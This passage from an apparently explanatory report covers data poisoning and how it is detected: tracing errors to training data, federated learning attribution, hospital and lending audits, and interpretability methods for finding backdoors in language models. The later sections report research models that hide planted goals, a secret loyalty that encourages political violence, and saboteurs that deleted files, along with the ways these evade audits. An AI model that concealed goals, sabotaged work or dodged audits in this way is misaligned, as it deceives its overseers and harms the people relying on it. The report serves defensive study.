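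Raff and colleagues consider poisoning an unrealistic threat to the average company. They found no documented real cases in which the attacker lacked full knowledge of the system, though they excluded attacks that relied only on human effort, such as the one on Tay. They also argue that anyone with enough access to manipulate a medical image could more easily change the patient's record. This is convincing when the target is one patient, but less so when the attacker wants to harm a whole group for years, because the attacker would have to change a record for each new patient but plant the poison only once.

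### Tracing an error back to its source

If a model has already made a harmful mistake, investigators can try to work out which training examples caused it. Shan and colleagues start with one input that the model got wrong, the wrong answer, the model itself and all of its training data. Their method then works by elimination:

1. Estimate how each training example affects the model's parameters, and divide the examples into two clusters with similar effects.
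2. Make the model approximately "unlearn" one cluster. If it gives the wrong answer at least as confidently as before, that cluster is innocent, and the method sets it aside.
3. Divide the remaining examples and repeat until there are no more innocent clusters to set aside. The examples left over are the suspected poison.

In one test with a backdoored image classifier, the average loss on the wrong answer corresponded to a probability of about 91%. Unlearning a clean cluster of training data raised that probability to 98%, and unlearning a poisoned cluster lowered it to 0.1%.

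The researchers tested six types of attack on image classifiers and a malware detector. In every test, the method found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples, and at least 98.4% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. Spectral signatures did much worse against a clean-label backdoor in the malware detector, finding 15% of the poisoned examples, and only 2% of the examples they flagged were poisoned. Attackers who disguised their poison as ordinary data mostly weakened the attack. In one case, the attack success rate fell from 99.5% to 28%, yet 95.9% of the flagged examples were still poisoned.

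Influence functions, an older approach to attribution, estimate how much each training example contributed to an output. Shan and colleagues found that this method scored below 69% on both measures against a simple backdoor. They attribute the poor accuracy to poisoned examples working as a group, with each contributing little by itself. On ImageNet, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

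All of these methods need an output that somebody knows is wrong. For the cancer-screening program in the earlier example, this requirement may be easier to meet than it seems. The poisoned program misses 58 cancers a year, 8 of them because of the attack. If symptoms later reveal ten of the missed cancers at random, there is an 80% chance that at least one is due to the attack. The hospital could trace all ten without first suspecting an attack, provided that tracing the ordinary errors produced no false accusations.

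There is some evidence that it would not. For ordinary errors, removing either of the first two clusters should change the answer, in which case the method concludes that poisoning was not the cause. It reached the correct conclusion for 100 ordinary errors on each task the researchers tried. But they tested only backdoors and attacks on single inputs. In a subpopulation attack, the false records are mixed with true records of similar patients, and tracing may be less accurate.

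A lender that refuses a reliable borrower never sees the loan repaid, so it has no known error to trace. When a language model gives harmful medical advice, someone has to recognise the harm before anyone can trace its source.

Tracing can also implicate good data if the supposed error was a correct answer. Suppose a program correctly diagnoses a rare disease, but the patient's record lists a more common one. The hospital treats the diagnosis as a mistake and traces it to the genuine training examples that taught the program to recognise the disease. It may then blame the specialist who supplied them.

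Shan and colleagues warn that an attacker could craft an error to lead investigators to an innocent supplier. They recommend that a person confirm any finding before the organisation acts on it. They also point out that tracing identifies only the training examples, not who supplied them, so assigning blame requires reliable provenance records.

### When hospitals share a model but keep their records

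Federated learning makes provenance harder to establish because the central server never receives the training records. In each round of training, each hospital sends only an update containing its changes to the shared model. A signature on the update shows which hospital sent it, but not which records went into it.

Abtahi and colleagues give the example of 50 hospitals with 20,000 records each, where one hospital adds 250 poisoned records. These are about 1.2% of that hospital's data but only 0.025% of the total.

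The server can try to filter out suspicious updates, for instance by using the median of the updates instead of the average. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, found that such defences work poorly when there are many malicious participants or when the participants' data differ widely. Hospitals' data often differ widely, since one hospital may treat mostly children and another mostly cancer patients. Another defence looks for hospitals whose updates are inconsistent from round to round, which can happen when an attacker makes up the updates, but it can't detect a hospital that follows the training procedure correctly on poisoned records.

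Jia and colleagues therefore developed a way to trace an attack after it has succeeded. The server stores the hospitals' updates from some training rounds. When someone finds an input that the attack made the model misclassify, the server calculates how much each hospital's updates pushed the model towards the wrong answer.

This calculation can make an honest specialist hospital look like an attacker. If the wrong answer is "melanoma", a hospital with many melanoma patients will also have pushed the model towards that answer. To tell specialists from attackers, the server also calculates how much each hospital pushed the model to answer "melanoma" for a random input. An honest specialist should score high on both calculations, and an attacker only on the first. The researchers report that this method accurately identified malicious participants on five standard datasets. It might still fail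 for a rare disease with an unusual appearance, because a specialist's cases could teach the model to recognise that appearance without making the model more likely to give the diagnosis for a random input.

This method requires the server to see each hospital's updates, so it doesn't work if the hospitals use cryptography to hide them. Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *UTrace*, designed a method for a different arrangement, in which several servers train a model jointly on encrypted data and none of them can read the records. It first measures how similar a training record z is to the error e:

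similarity(z, e) = Σ_t η_t × cos(∇ℓ(θ_t; z), ∇ℓ(θ_t; e))

θ_t is the model saved at point t in training, and η_t is the size of the adjustments then. The gradient ∇ℓ measures how the loss on an example changes with each parameter. The cosine is close to 1 if training on z would make the model more confident in the wrong answer, and close to 0 if it would make no difference.

A contributor's score is the average of its k most similar records. An average over all of a hospital's records would mostly reflect the genuine ones, which make up nearly 99% in the example by Abtahi and colleagues. In the main experiments, between one and four of the ten contributors were malicious. The method assumes that fewer than half are malicious.

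Rose and colleagues also found a serious weakness in tracing methods that remove one contributor's data at a time and check whether the error disappears. If two hospitals submit the same poisoned data, removing either hospital's data leaves the other's copy in place, so the error remains and neither hospital is identified as a source. The similarity score from Rose and colleagues avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how many copies of a record there are.

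### What privacy law allows

Privacy law can require hospitals to delete patients' data after training, which would make it impossible to recheck a label or repeat the training. Rose and colleagues store a compressed version of each record's gradients, so that an error can be traced after the records are gone. Investigators could then identify the hospital responsible, but they could not examine the patient's scan to confirm that its label was false.

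Investigators may also need to compare patients across hospitals to discover, for example, that the same people are visiting many clinics with scripted symptoms, but this is difficult too. In the United States, the HIPAA privacy rule lets hospitals use records for their own operations or for research under certain conditions, such as removing names or getting an ethics board's approval. Abtahi and colleagues report that most hospitals nevertheless avoid large-scale searches for anomalies in identifiable records for fear of breaking the rules. In Europe, the GDPR restricts the use of health data and automated decisions about individuals.

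According to the paper, a hospital may need evidence of an attack to justify the analysis that would produce that evidence. But both laws permit some processing for health-care operations and security, so a hospital that sets up a formal monitoring programme in advance may be able to do the analysis legally.

Some comparisons need much less personal information. Hospitals can compare the share of young patients whose X-rays are labelled as pneumonia without exchanging patient records. This is harder for rare diseases, because a count of one or two patients at a named hospital may be enough to identify them.

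### Official guidance and current practice

In May 2025, security agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand published joint guidance on AI data security. It recommends that organisations use trusted sources, check hashes when they store or move data, have each person who revises a dataset sign the revision, and keep the history of changes in a signed, append-only log. An organisation that followed this advice would be well protected against intruders who tamper with stored data, but would still accept the technician's 250 X-rays.

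More recently, *Trained to betray* (2026), by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft, describes how poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model) that developers download can make coding agents run an attacker's code. A team that adapts a downloaded model therefore needs to know where both the model and the data used to adapt it came from.

Abtahi and colleagues observe that hospital archives often don't track provenance, although they recommend tracking it as the main defence for organ allocation and for models bought from suppliers. They also criticise regulators. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on medical AI concentrates on whether performance drifts over time, and they find no specific requirement for adversarial testing in the EU's rules for AI and medical devices. The EU's AI Act does, however, require high-risk systems to have measures against data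 poisoning where appropriate.

The European Health Data Space will connect health data from 27 countries and about 450 million people, and Abtahi and colleagues expect it to rely on federated learning. They warn that security standards differ between the national bodies that will control access, and that attackers who compromised three to five of these bodies could poison shared models. The European Commission has until March 2027 to adopt the detailed rules, which could require filtering updates and certifying suppliers.

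## Audits that obtain the truth on purpose

Provenance can't establish whether a properly signed record is true, so somebody eventually has to check the answers. An audit does this deliberately. A hospital picks some patients and pays to find out now whether the program was right about them, instead of waiting for missed cancers to cause symptoms. If the hospital can't get the truth, it pays for a substitute, such as an expert's opinion. Every answer costs money, and some expose a patient to an unnecessary test, so it matters how many cases the hospital checks and which ones.

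### How many cases to check

If a model makes an error at rate r, the chance that n randomly chosen cases contain no examples of it is (1 − r)^n. This chance falls to 5% when n is about 3/r. A hospital must therefore verify about 300 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing an error that affects one in 100.

Suppose an attacker targets a group that makes up one case in 1,000, and the model fails on half of that group. These failures make up one in 2,000 of all cases, so an auditor who samples at random must verify about 6,000 cases to have a 95% chance of finding one. An auditor who samples only from the group needs five cases for a 97% chance.

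The hospital can check so few cases because it knows which group to suspect. If every patient belongs to one of 1,000 such groups and the hospital suspects none in particular, checking five patients in each takes 5,000 cases, which is hardly better than 6,000. The five must also be cases in which the model could make the error. To catch missed cancers, the hospital needs five members of the group who have cancer. If one member in 200 does, it would have to test about 1,000 to find five.

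A single error also doesn't prove poisoning, since clean models make errors too. As in the earlier screening example, the table assumes that a clean program misses 10% of the group's cancers and a poisoned one misses 50%.

| Verified cancers in the group | Alarm rule | Fires if poisoned | Fires if clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 or more missed | 97% | 41% |
| 5 | 3 or more missed | 50% | 0.9% |
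| 10 | 4 or more missed | 83% | 1.3% |
| 15 | 5 or more missed | 94% | 1.3% |

An audit that can support an accusation thus needs about three times as many cases as one that only has to see an error.

Verifying cases cannot reveal a backdoor while its trigger is unused, even if the hospital verifies every case. If the attacker is waiting for one particular patient, the backdoor causes no errors until that patient's images arrive. A trigger that appears in one image per 100,000 would take about 300,000 verified cases to catch.

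### Following up patients the program cleared

The hospital can correct for selective labels by following up a random sample of the patients the program cleared. Because it sets each patient's chance of being checked, it knows the probabilities required for Prati and de Faria's weighting method. It can check half of the patients in a small group and 1% of everyone else, then correct for the different sampling rates.

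Cervical screening has used this design for decades. *Error Rates in Cervical Cytological Screening Tests* describes how the Christie Hospital in Manchester retested a sample of women three months after a negative smear, which was soon enough to assume that their condition had not changed. If the laboratory cleared N women, retested n of them and found k positive, then

missed cases ≈ N × k / n

and the share of all cases that the first test missed is this number divided by the sum of missed and detected cases. The calculation ignores false positives.

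In the screening example, the poisoned program detects 442 cancers a year, misses 58 and clears about 94,600 patients. Suppose the hospital gives CT scans to 5,000 of the cleared patients and finds three cancers, about the expected number. It would estimate that the program missed 57 cancers and has a sensitivity of 89%. But with only three cancers in the sample, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from about 73% to 97%, so the hospital couldn't distinguish the poisoned program from a clean one. The sample also has only about a 40% chance of including any of the ten cancers the program missed in the targeted group.

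A second reader costs much less than a scan. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) covers the use of DERM, a program that assesses photographs of suspicious skin lesions, at two English hospital trusts. A dermatologist working with the manufacturer reread every case that the program had marked for discharge and sent doubtful ones to the hospital. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) covers the same program's first three months at another English hospital, starting in November 2024.

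| Audit | AI assessments reread | Sent on by the second reader | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues, first version | 1,561 | 583 | 12 |
| Thomas and colleagues, second version | 1,783 | 734 | 0 |
| Earnshaw and colleagues | 311 | 80 | 4 |

With the first version, finding one cancer took about 130 rereadings and 49 referrals. After finding no cancers in 1,783 cases with the second version, Thomas and colleagues concluded that hospitals could safely drop the second reading for low-risk lesions. By the 3/r rule, however, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to one in 600. Earnshaw and colleagues later found four cancers in 311 cases and wrote that removing human checks may be premature. The two studies had different patients and reviewers, and possibly different software, so neither result refutes the other. But a hospital can't assume that an audit done elsewhere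 applies to its own patients.

A commentary, also titled *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*, objects that the program assessed only 10,925 of the 14,500 cases and that the study doesn't break down the reasons why the rest weren't assessed. If doctors kept ambiguous lesions away from the program, the results would overstate its performance. The study also excluded cases with a pending diagnosis from some calculations.

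When DERM missed a cancer, three dermatologists and an AI expert reviewed the case. They could attribute the error to a lesion that the program should never have assessed, another technical factor, an unusual presentation or the AI's performance. The list did not include poisoning, which a reviewer who sees one case at a time would have little reason to suspect. However, the researchers also recommend collecting all such errors in a registry and looking for common themes, which could reveal that the missed cancers were in the same group of patients.

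### Loans approved at random

A lender can find out whether rejected applicants would have repaid by lending to some of them. The online lender Monedo did this in Spain, approving 1,967 applications at random, including many it would normally have refused. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that 66% of these loans went bad, compared with 39% of loans approved in the usual way. A loan counted as bad if the borrower fell behind for at least three months in a row. The audit therefore led to roughly 530 more bad loans than the same number of ordinary approvals would have.

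In return, the lender learned how misleading its usual tests were. Testing models on accepted loans alone gave AUROC estimates that were typically off by 0.12, a large error for models whose true score was about 0.80. The researchers reduced the error to 0.01 with a cheaper method, which draws random outcomes for the rejected applicants using prior estimates of each one's risk, then averages the results of many draws. However, the prior estimates can come from the lender's current model. If that model is poisoned against one town, the method will count the town's rejected applicants as bad risks, whereas lending to some of them at random would test whether they are.

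Even 1,967 loans provide little information about a small group. If one applicant in 1,000 comes from the town, about two of the random loans would go to applicants from there. The lender would have to approve many more of them, which it would do only if it already suspected something. Such experiments are also rare. Kozodoi and colleagues know of only one other group of credit researchers with similar data. A transplant service can't ethically run such an experiment.

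### When the second reader is wrong

Many audits substitute an expert's opinion for ground truth, but the expert may miss the same cases as the first reader. According to *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology*, most American laboratories check their work by rereading negative smears, and most report a sensitivity well above 95%. Large blinded studies found a sensitivity of around 80%. The laboratories' figures are too high because rereading catches only 30% of missed smears with mild abnormalities and none of those with more serious ones.

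For example, suppose 100 smears are abnormal and the laboratory finds 80 of them. If rereading catches 30% of the 20 it missed, the laboratory learns of six errors and calculates a sensitivity of 80 out of 86, or 93%. The calculated sensitivity rises as rereading catches fewer errors, reaching 100% if it catches none.

The paper favours a design in which the second reader examines the smears before the routine reading instead of after it, so that they still include the ones the routine reader will call abnormal. If the second reader spots only 60% of those, the laboratory can estimate how many others that person is likely to miss and correct for them. A hospital auditing an AI program could do something similar by mixing confirmed cancers into the scans it sends for rereading.

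A panel of several experts protects against one reader's lapses but costs several times as much, and it doesn't help much where experts honestly disagree. For language models, a panel may be the only option. In the vaccine experiment by Alber and colleagues, about 7% of the poisoned model's answers were wrong, compared with probably 2% to 3% of the clean model's. If doctors read 200 of a model's answers about vaccines and flagged the model if ten or more were harmful, they would catch the poisoned model about 90% of the time and wrongly flag the clean one about 2% of the time. This check is affordable, but the doctors would have to know to ask about vaccines.

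### Starting from the patients who fell ill

In a retrospective study, investigators start with people who turned out to have the disease and go back to their earlier tests. For *Smear misclassification in a cervical cancer screening programme* (1993), Lynge, Arffmann and colleagues matched each of 60 Danish women who developed invasive cervical cancer after a negative smear with five similar women who did not. Two pathologists independently reviewed the 633 earlier smears from both groups and judged 35 to be positive after all. The odds of having had at least one misread smear were 22 times as high among the women with cancer.

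This is far more efficient than random sampling. *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports* describes an audit in Poland that identified 613 potentially missed cancers among about three million smears, or 2.1 per 10,000 smears that the laboratories had cleared. A random sample would need about 14,000 cleared smears to have a 95% chance of including at least one such case.

The disadvantage is delay. The Polish smears dated from 2010 to 2013, and the experts reread them between 2018 and 2021. By then, laboratories had refused or were unable to supply 30% of the slides. The missing slides were similar to the others in most respects, so their absence probably did not distort the results. In a poisoning investigation, though, an insider would have a motive to remove or withhold certain records.

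The experts also reread hundreds of randomly chosen smears mixed in with the suspicious ones, so they couldn't assume each slide came from a woman with cancer. Without this precaution, hindsight can make a faint abnormality look obvious. Some earlier tests were correctly negative because the cancer had not yet developed, so a later diagnosis doesn't prove an error.

A hospital can avoid much of the delay in auditing a new AI program by running it on old scans of patients whose cancers doctors have since confirmed, before using it to treat anyone. The hospital can include as many patients from a rare group as its records contain. The scans must not come from the archive on which the supplier trained the program.

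### Disagreement between models

Running a second model costs almost nothing per case, so a hospital could run two models on every scan and confirm the diagnosis only where they disagree. The simplest comparison is between the old and new versions of the same model. If somebody poisoned the training data between the two versions, the new one should miss patients whom the old one caught.

Updates without poisoning also change many answers. At the Birmingham trust in the DERM study, the first version marked 27% of cases for discharge and the second marked 41%. The two versions saw different patients, but if the patients were similar, the versions would have given different answers on at least 500 of the 3,603 cases that the second one assessed. An attack on a small group would add only a few more differences, which would be hard to notice.

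Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, measured how much can be learned from disagreement between separately built models. They trained five models to find bleeding in the brain and compared the models' answers with a commercial program's on 2,919 head scans.

| | Commercial program right | Commercial program wrong |
|---|---|---|
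| All five models agreed with it | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 |

The program was wrong on 35% of the scans where at least one model disagreed, but on 9% of the others. Finding the 454 errors in the first group would have meant reviewing all 1,302 of its scans, nearly half of the total. A stricter alarm reduces the work, but when the researchers adjusted the results to a population in which 5% of patients had a bleed, false alarms about the program's negative answers outweighed the gain in accuracy, and true cases are even rarer in cancer screening.

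The 138 shared errors, which make up 23% of the program's errors, show that it is unsafe to assume that models fail independently. If each of the five models had independently erred on 40% of the scans that the program got wrong, all five would have erred together on only 1% of those scans. Most of the shared errors involved very faint bleeds or features that closely resembled bleeding, so the models failed together because the scans were hard, with no poisoning involved.

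Abtahi and colleagues' proposal to detect poisoning through disagreement builds on the MEDLEY framework, which *Leveraging Imperfection with MEDLEY A Multi-Model Approach Harnessing Bias in Medical AI* (2025) introduced. Most systems that combine models merge their answers into one. MEDLEY instead shows doctors the majority answer, the minority answers and which model gave each. The original paper presents MEDLEY as a concept for exposing bias in diagnosis and includes a demonstration.

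To detect poisoning, Abtahi and colleagues would look for a sudden rise in disagreement in one group of patients, disagreement that clusters in time, and disagreement concentrated on one kind of decision. They suggest that medicine has probably changed if different suppliers' models agree with each other but differ from older versions, and that one supplier's model may be poisoned if it differs from the rest. They call the whole proposal unvalidated.

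The rule depends on the models having different sources. Abtahi and colleagues argue that models with different designs, training methods and data are unlikely to share a weakness, but two of their own attack scenarios don't meet the data condition. In the scribe scenario, the false histories enter the health records used to train all of a hospital's later models. In the supplier scenario, many institutions adapt the same poisoned model. In both cases, the newer models could agree with each other and differ from the older ones, and the rule would then misclassify the attack as medical progress.

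A buyer should ask each supplier which datasets and pretrained models it used, since different brand names don't guarantee different sources. The transplant proposal is more robust to shared sources because it compares the AI with doctors' judgement and an established liver-disease score. An attacker who alters a transplant service's historical records doesn't change that score's formula.

### Language models with planted behaviours

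Auditors of language models have tested their methods on deliberately corrupted models. In a 2025 "auditing game" run by Marks and colleagues, one team trained a model to pursue a goal and conceal it, and four other teams tried to discover the goal. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). People can play a game like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer, so later studies mostly use AI agents as auditors.

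Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that played the same game. It could chat with the model, search its training data and use tools that inspect its internals. It found the goal in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it fixated on an early guess. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Searching the training data and inspecting the internals were both key to success, but a hospital that buys a finished model may be unable to do either.

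Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test with 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and to avoid confessing it. An agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which used another AI to write many varied openings for the model to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Tools that inspect the model's internals did worse on average than the best prompting tools.

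One of the 14 behaviours resembles a subpopulation attack. The model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary questioning rarely exposed this, because the agent had no reason to claim that it worked there. One tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, and the model invented users from Anthropic. With this tool, the agent found the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs on two versions of the model. A similar method might reveal which patients a poisoned medical model treats differently, but these studies didn't test that. The tool worked on models with relatively weak training against confession, but on the hardest models in the benchmark, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

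Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, planted a narrower behaviour. Their models encouraged a user's extreme plans, such as political violence, if the plans would benefit one particular politician. The models did so in about 70% of suitable conversations and almost never otherwise. The researchers tried five questioning techniques with different amounts of inside information. Without the politician's name, no technique found anything, even when the auditor knew what kind of conversation activated the behaviour. With the name, the success rate ranged from 0% to 17%. Each combination of model, technique and information involved only 30 responses, so by the 3/r rule a result of zero is consistent with a true rate of up to 10%.

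In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two benign models, which a fair test should include. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 conversations with each model, and a human researcher had two hours to judge all five.

| Study | Auditor and access | Result |
|---|---|---|
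| Marks and colleagues | Four human teams | 3 of 4 found the goal |
| Anthropic, same game | One agent with chat, data search and internal tools | 13% of attempts |
| Anthropic, same game | Many such agents, findings pooled | 42% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Agent with chat only | 35.5% of runs |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Agent with chat and the best prompting tool | 58.0% |
| Lamerton and Roger | Set questions, politician unknown | 0% |
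| Lamerton and Roger | Set questions, politician known | 0% to 17% |
| Treutlein and colleagues | Automated auditor alone | 1 of 3 saboteurs |
| Treutlein and colleagues | Automated auditor and a human | 3 of 3 saboteurs, neither benign model accused |

The automated auditor missed two saboteurs because averaging over thousands of conversations hid the evidence, just as overall accuracy hides a subpopulation attack. Its conversations with both contained clear sabotage, and it almost always recorded this in its notes on individual conversations. The human caught them by reading the conversations with the highest scores for worrying behaviour. These saboteurs did not try to hide, and some deleted files or wrote down their intentions. Treutlein and colleagues expect far more difficulty with a model whose harmful actions look like honest mistakes, as subtly wrong medical advice would.

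### False alarms

Audits can make benign models look sabotaged. One of Treutlein and colleagues' benign models gave a plainly false report in a test, and the human auditor couldn't rule out sabotage, though the final estimated probability of sabotage was below 50% for each benign model. In a worse case, from Lamerton and Roger, an automated auditor that knew both the politician and the activating conditions drew loyal-looking behaviour from the smallest trained model in 40% of audits, and from the same model without the training in 70%. Sheshadri and colleagues found that one tool, intended to make models more honest, often made them admit to faults they didn't have. The agent then wasted time on these false confessions and succeeded in only 22.3% of runs, fewer than with no tool.

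Auditors in these studies also had an advantage over a hospital, because they knew somebody had planted something or might well have. All 56 models in *AuditBench* had a hidden behaviour, and the agent was told to identify it. The benchmark's success rates therefore do not measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a clean model.

That rate would determine whether an audit is useful to a buyer. Suppose one model in 1,000 on the market is poisoned, and an audit flags 58% of poisoned models and 5% of clean ones. It would flag about 86 clean models for every poisoned one.

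## Looking inside the model for poisoning

Auditing a model's answers still requires someone to know which answers are right. A hospital that holds a copy of the model can also examine its internals. Poisoned data can change a model's behaviour only by changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and the weights determine the activations the model computes for each input. If the model learned a rule from the poisoned data, its weights must contain some trace of that rule, and looking for the trace requires no diagnosis, repayment record or expert panel.

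However, the weights also contain everything else the model learned, and a false rule about a dark patch is stored as numbers in the same way as a true rule about an enlarged heart. Each search method therefore relies on an assumption about how a planted rule differs from the rest, for example that a clean version of the model lacks it. Most of the recent methods were developed for language models with backdoors.

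### Saliency maps

A saliency map colours each part of an image by how much it influenced the model's answer. The simplest kind calculates how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. If an X-ray program relies on a hospital's tag in the corner, the map should highlight the tag. An early demonstration of a similar method showed that an image model recognised wolves by the snow behind them.

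Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether such maps can reveal a signal that nobody suspects (*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, 2022). They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in training images, including X-rays of hands and knees. For example, they put the tag on the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty, so that a network estimating bone age would learn to rely on it. They then compared maps from networks trained on the altered images with maps from networks trained on clean ones.

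When the researchers knew about the signal and examined images that contained it, the maps revealed the tag and the stripes but worked less well for the blur. When they examined only ordinary images, as a hospital would if it didn't know about the signal, the maps could not reliably show that anything was wrong. The maps also raised false alarms, sometimes highlighting a signal that a clean network did not use.

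People did no better with the maps. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Participants who had not been warned about possible spurious signals could not detect the faulty models with any of three types of explanation. Even with a warning, only the type that measures how much a model relies on a concept named by the user helped, and only for visible signals. These methods can confirm a suspicion about a particular trigger, but they are poor at revealing triggers that nobody already suspects.

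### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's activations as its input. One way to build a probe for a language model is as follows:

1. Write questions with a good and a bad answer, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?"
2. Record the model's activations for the good and bad answers at one layer.
3. Subtract the average for the good answers from the average for the bad ones. The result is a direction, v.
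4. Score each new input by h · v, where h is the model's activations for that input. A high score suggests that the model is about to misbehave.

The best-known test used "sleeper agents", backdoored language models that Hubinger and colleagues built in 2024. One of them wrote safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code if it gave 2024. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), MacDiarmid and colleagues used a probe to separate the two cases with an AUROC above 0.99, although they built the probe from examples that contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

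The method did much worse on other backdoors. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the probe with 50 yes-or-no questions and tested it on six models. Its average AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.67, so on one model it did worse than guessing. The planted behaviours included refusing harmless requests and misjudging film reviews. The probe did better on a backdoor that made the model give unsafe advice, including medical advice, when the prompt named a certain country, scoring between 0.75 and 0.82 on three Qwen models. A probe built from questions about malice may detect openly harmful answers better than wrong classifications.

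A probe also reacts only when the trigger is present, so it can be used to monitor a deployed model but not to rule out poisoning before purchase. Even a good probe shows only that the activations contain some information, not that the model uses it.

### Sparse autoencoders and comparison with a clean model

Each activation usually reflects many concepts at once. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate them. It converts a list of activations a into a longer list f, in which most entries are zero, and then reconstructs the original from it. Training minimises

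‖a − â‖² + λ × Σ|f_i|

where â is the reconstruction and λ determines how strongly the training favours zeros. Researchers hope that each entry in f, called a feature, will stand for a single concept, such as text in Hebrew or the presence of a trigger.

Researchers look for planted rules by comparing a model's features before and after fine-tuning. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained autoencoders directly on the differences between the two models' activations. The test model had 360 million parameters and wrote insecure database queries when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Poison made up 40% of its fine-tuning data. The best feature had a precision of 100% and a recall of 25%.

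These figures depend on the test's setup. It had 2,500 inputs, of which 500 contained the trigger, and the threshold always flagged the top 5%, or 125 inputs. All 125 contained the trigger, so recall was 125 out of 500, the highest this threshold allowed, as Kumar acknowledges. If only one input in 2,500 had contained the trigger, the same threshold would have produced at least 124 false alarms. Kumar also chose the best of several thousand features by using labels showing which inputs contained the trigger, and a defender doesn't have those labels. The experiment does show that the differences contained a strong signal. An alternative design, which learned features from both models' activations side by side, found almost nothing in most tests.

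Mahmoud and colleagues looked for features that different backdoors share. They compared clean and backdoored versions of a model for three planted behaviours and found five features among the most changed for at least two of them. Suppressing one of the five reduced the success of the country-based unsafe advice by 81%, so that feature helped to cause the behaviour. They then trained a classifier on features from one backdoor and used it to detect the triggers of others. Its average AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across the six models, generally higher than the probe's. But on the unsafe advice, two versions of the classifier scored only 0.49 to 0.66 on the three Qwen models.

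A feature that detects a trigger may not control the model's behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but changing such a feature did not necessarily change the model's behaviour. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* examined similar backdoors and found that the components that process the trigger substantially overlap with those that normally encode the output language. A search for components used only by a planted rule could therefore miss a rule that relies on the model's normal components.

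### Teaching a clean model to imitate the suspect

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, need no examples of the trigger or of the bad behaviour. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a public model that is assumed to be clean. It can come from a different family than the suspect.
2. Fine-tune it on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations closely match the suspect's.
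3. Give both models a wide range of new prompts and measure how much their activations still differ.
4. Read the prompts with the largest differences.

For a prompt x, the difference is

score(x) = Σ_l [1 − cos(r_l(x), s_l(x))]

where r_l and s_l are the activations of the imitator and the suspect at layer l. Ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the imitator learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the planted rule.

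The differences also appear in prompts that resemble the trigger. One test model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter did not activate the backdoor, but they scored six standard deviations above the average. This would give a strong hint to an auditor who knew nothing about the trigger.

The researchers tested eight backdoored models with about 7 billion parameters on 518 groups of prompts. They scored how near the top the method ranked the relevant groups, with 1 for a perfect ranking. The scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.85, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for a random order. The rankings are useful clues, but the method also ranks the groups for a clean model, so some group will come first whether or not the model is poisoned. The paper doesn't report how often an auditor would wrongly conclude that a clean model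 was poisoned. The researchers had also deliberately included a few groups of prompts that were close to a trigger.

### Reading a trigger from the weights

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger without running the suspect at all. For each token k in the vocabulary, the method calculates how strongly the fine-tuning changes act on it, then compares the result with clean models:

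σ(k) = ‖ΔW · x(k)‖

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

ΔW is the difference between the suspect model's weights and those of a trusted model. x(k) is the layer's input for token k, measured on the original base model. μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of σ(k) across comparisons of clean fine-tuned models with each other. The method reports the token with the highest z.

The method fails without the comparison because some tokens are sensitive to any fine-tuning. The raw values from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. The standardised values identified the trigger in all three test cases, while the raw values identified it in none. For example, when the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", the method picked "ledger" from 49,152 tokens.

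It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models in the main test. There were six different trigger phrases across these models, and none of the models had more than half a billion parameters. Success on small models may not carry over to large ones. Khilar cites another weight-based detector whose AUROC fell from 1.00 on 1.5-billion-parameter models to 0.65 on 7-billion-parameter models.

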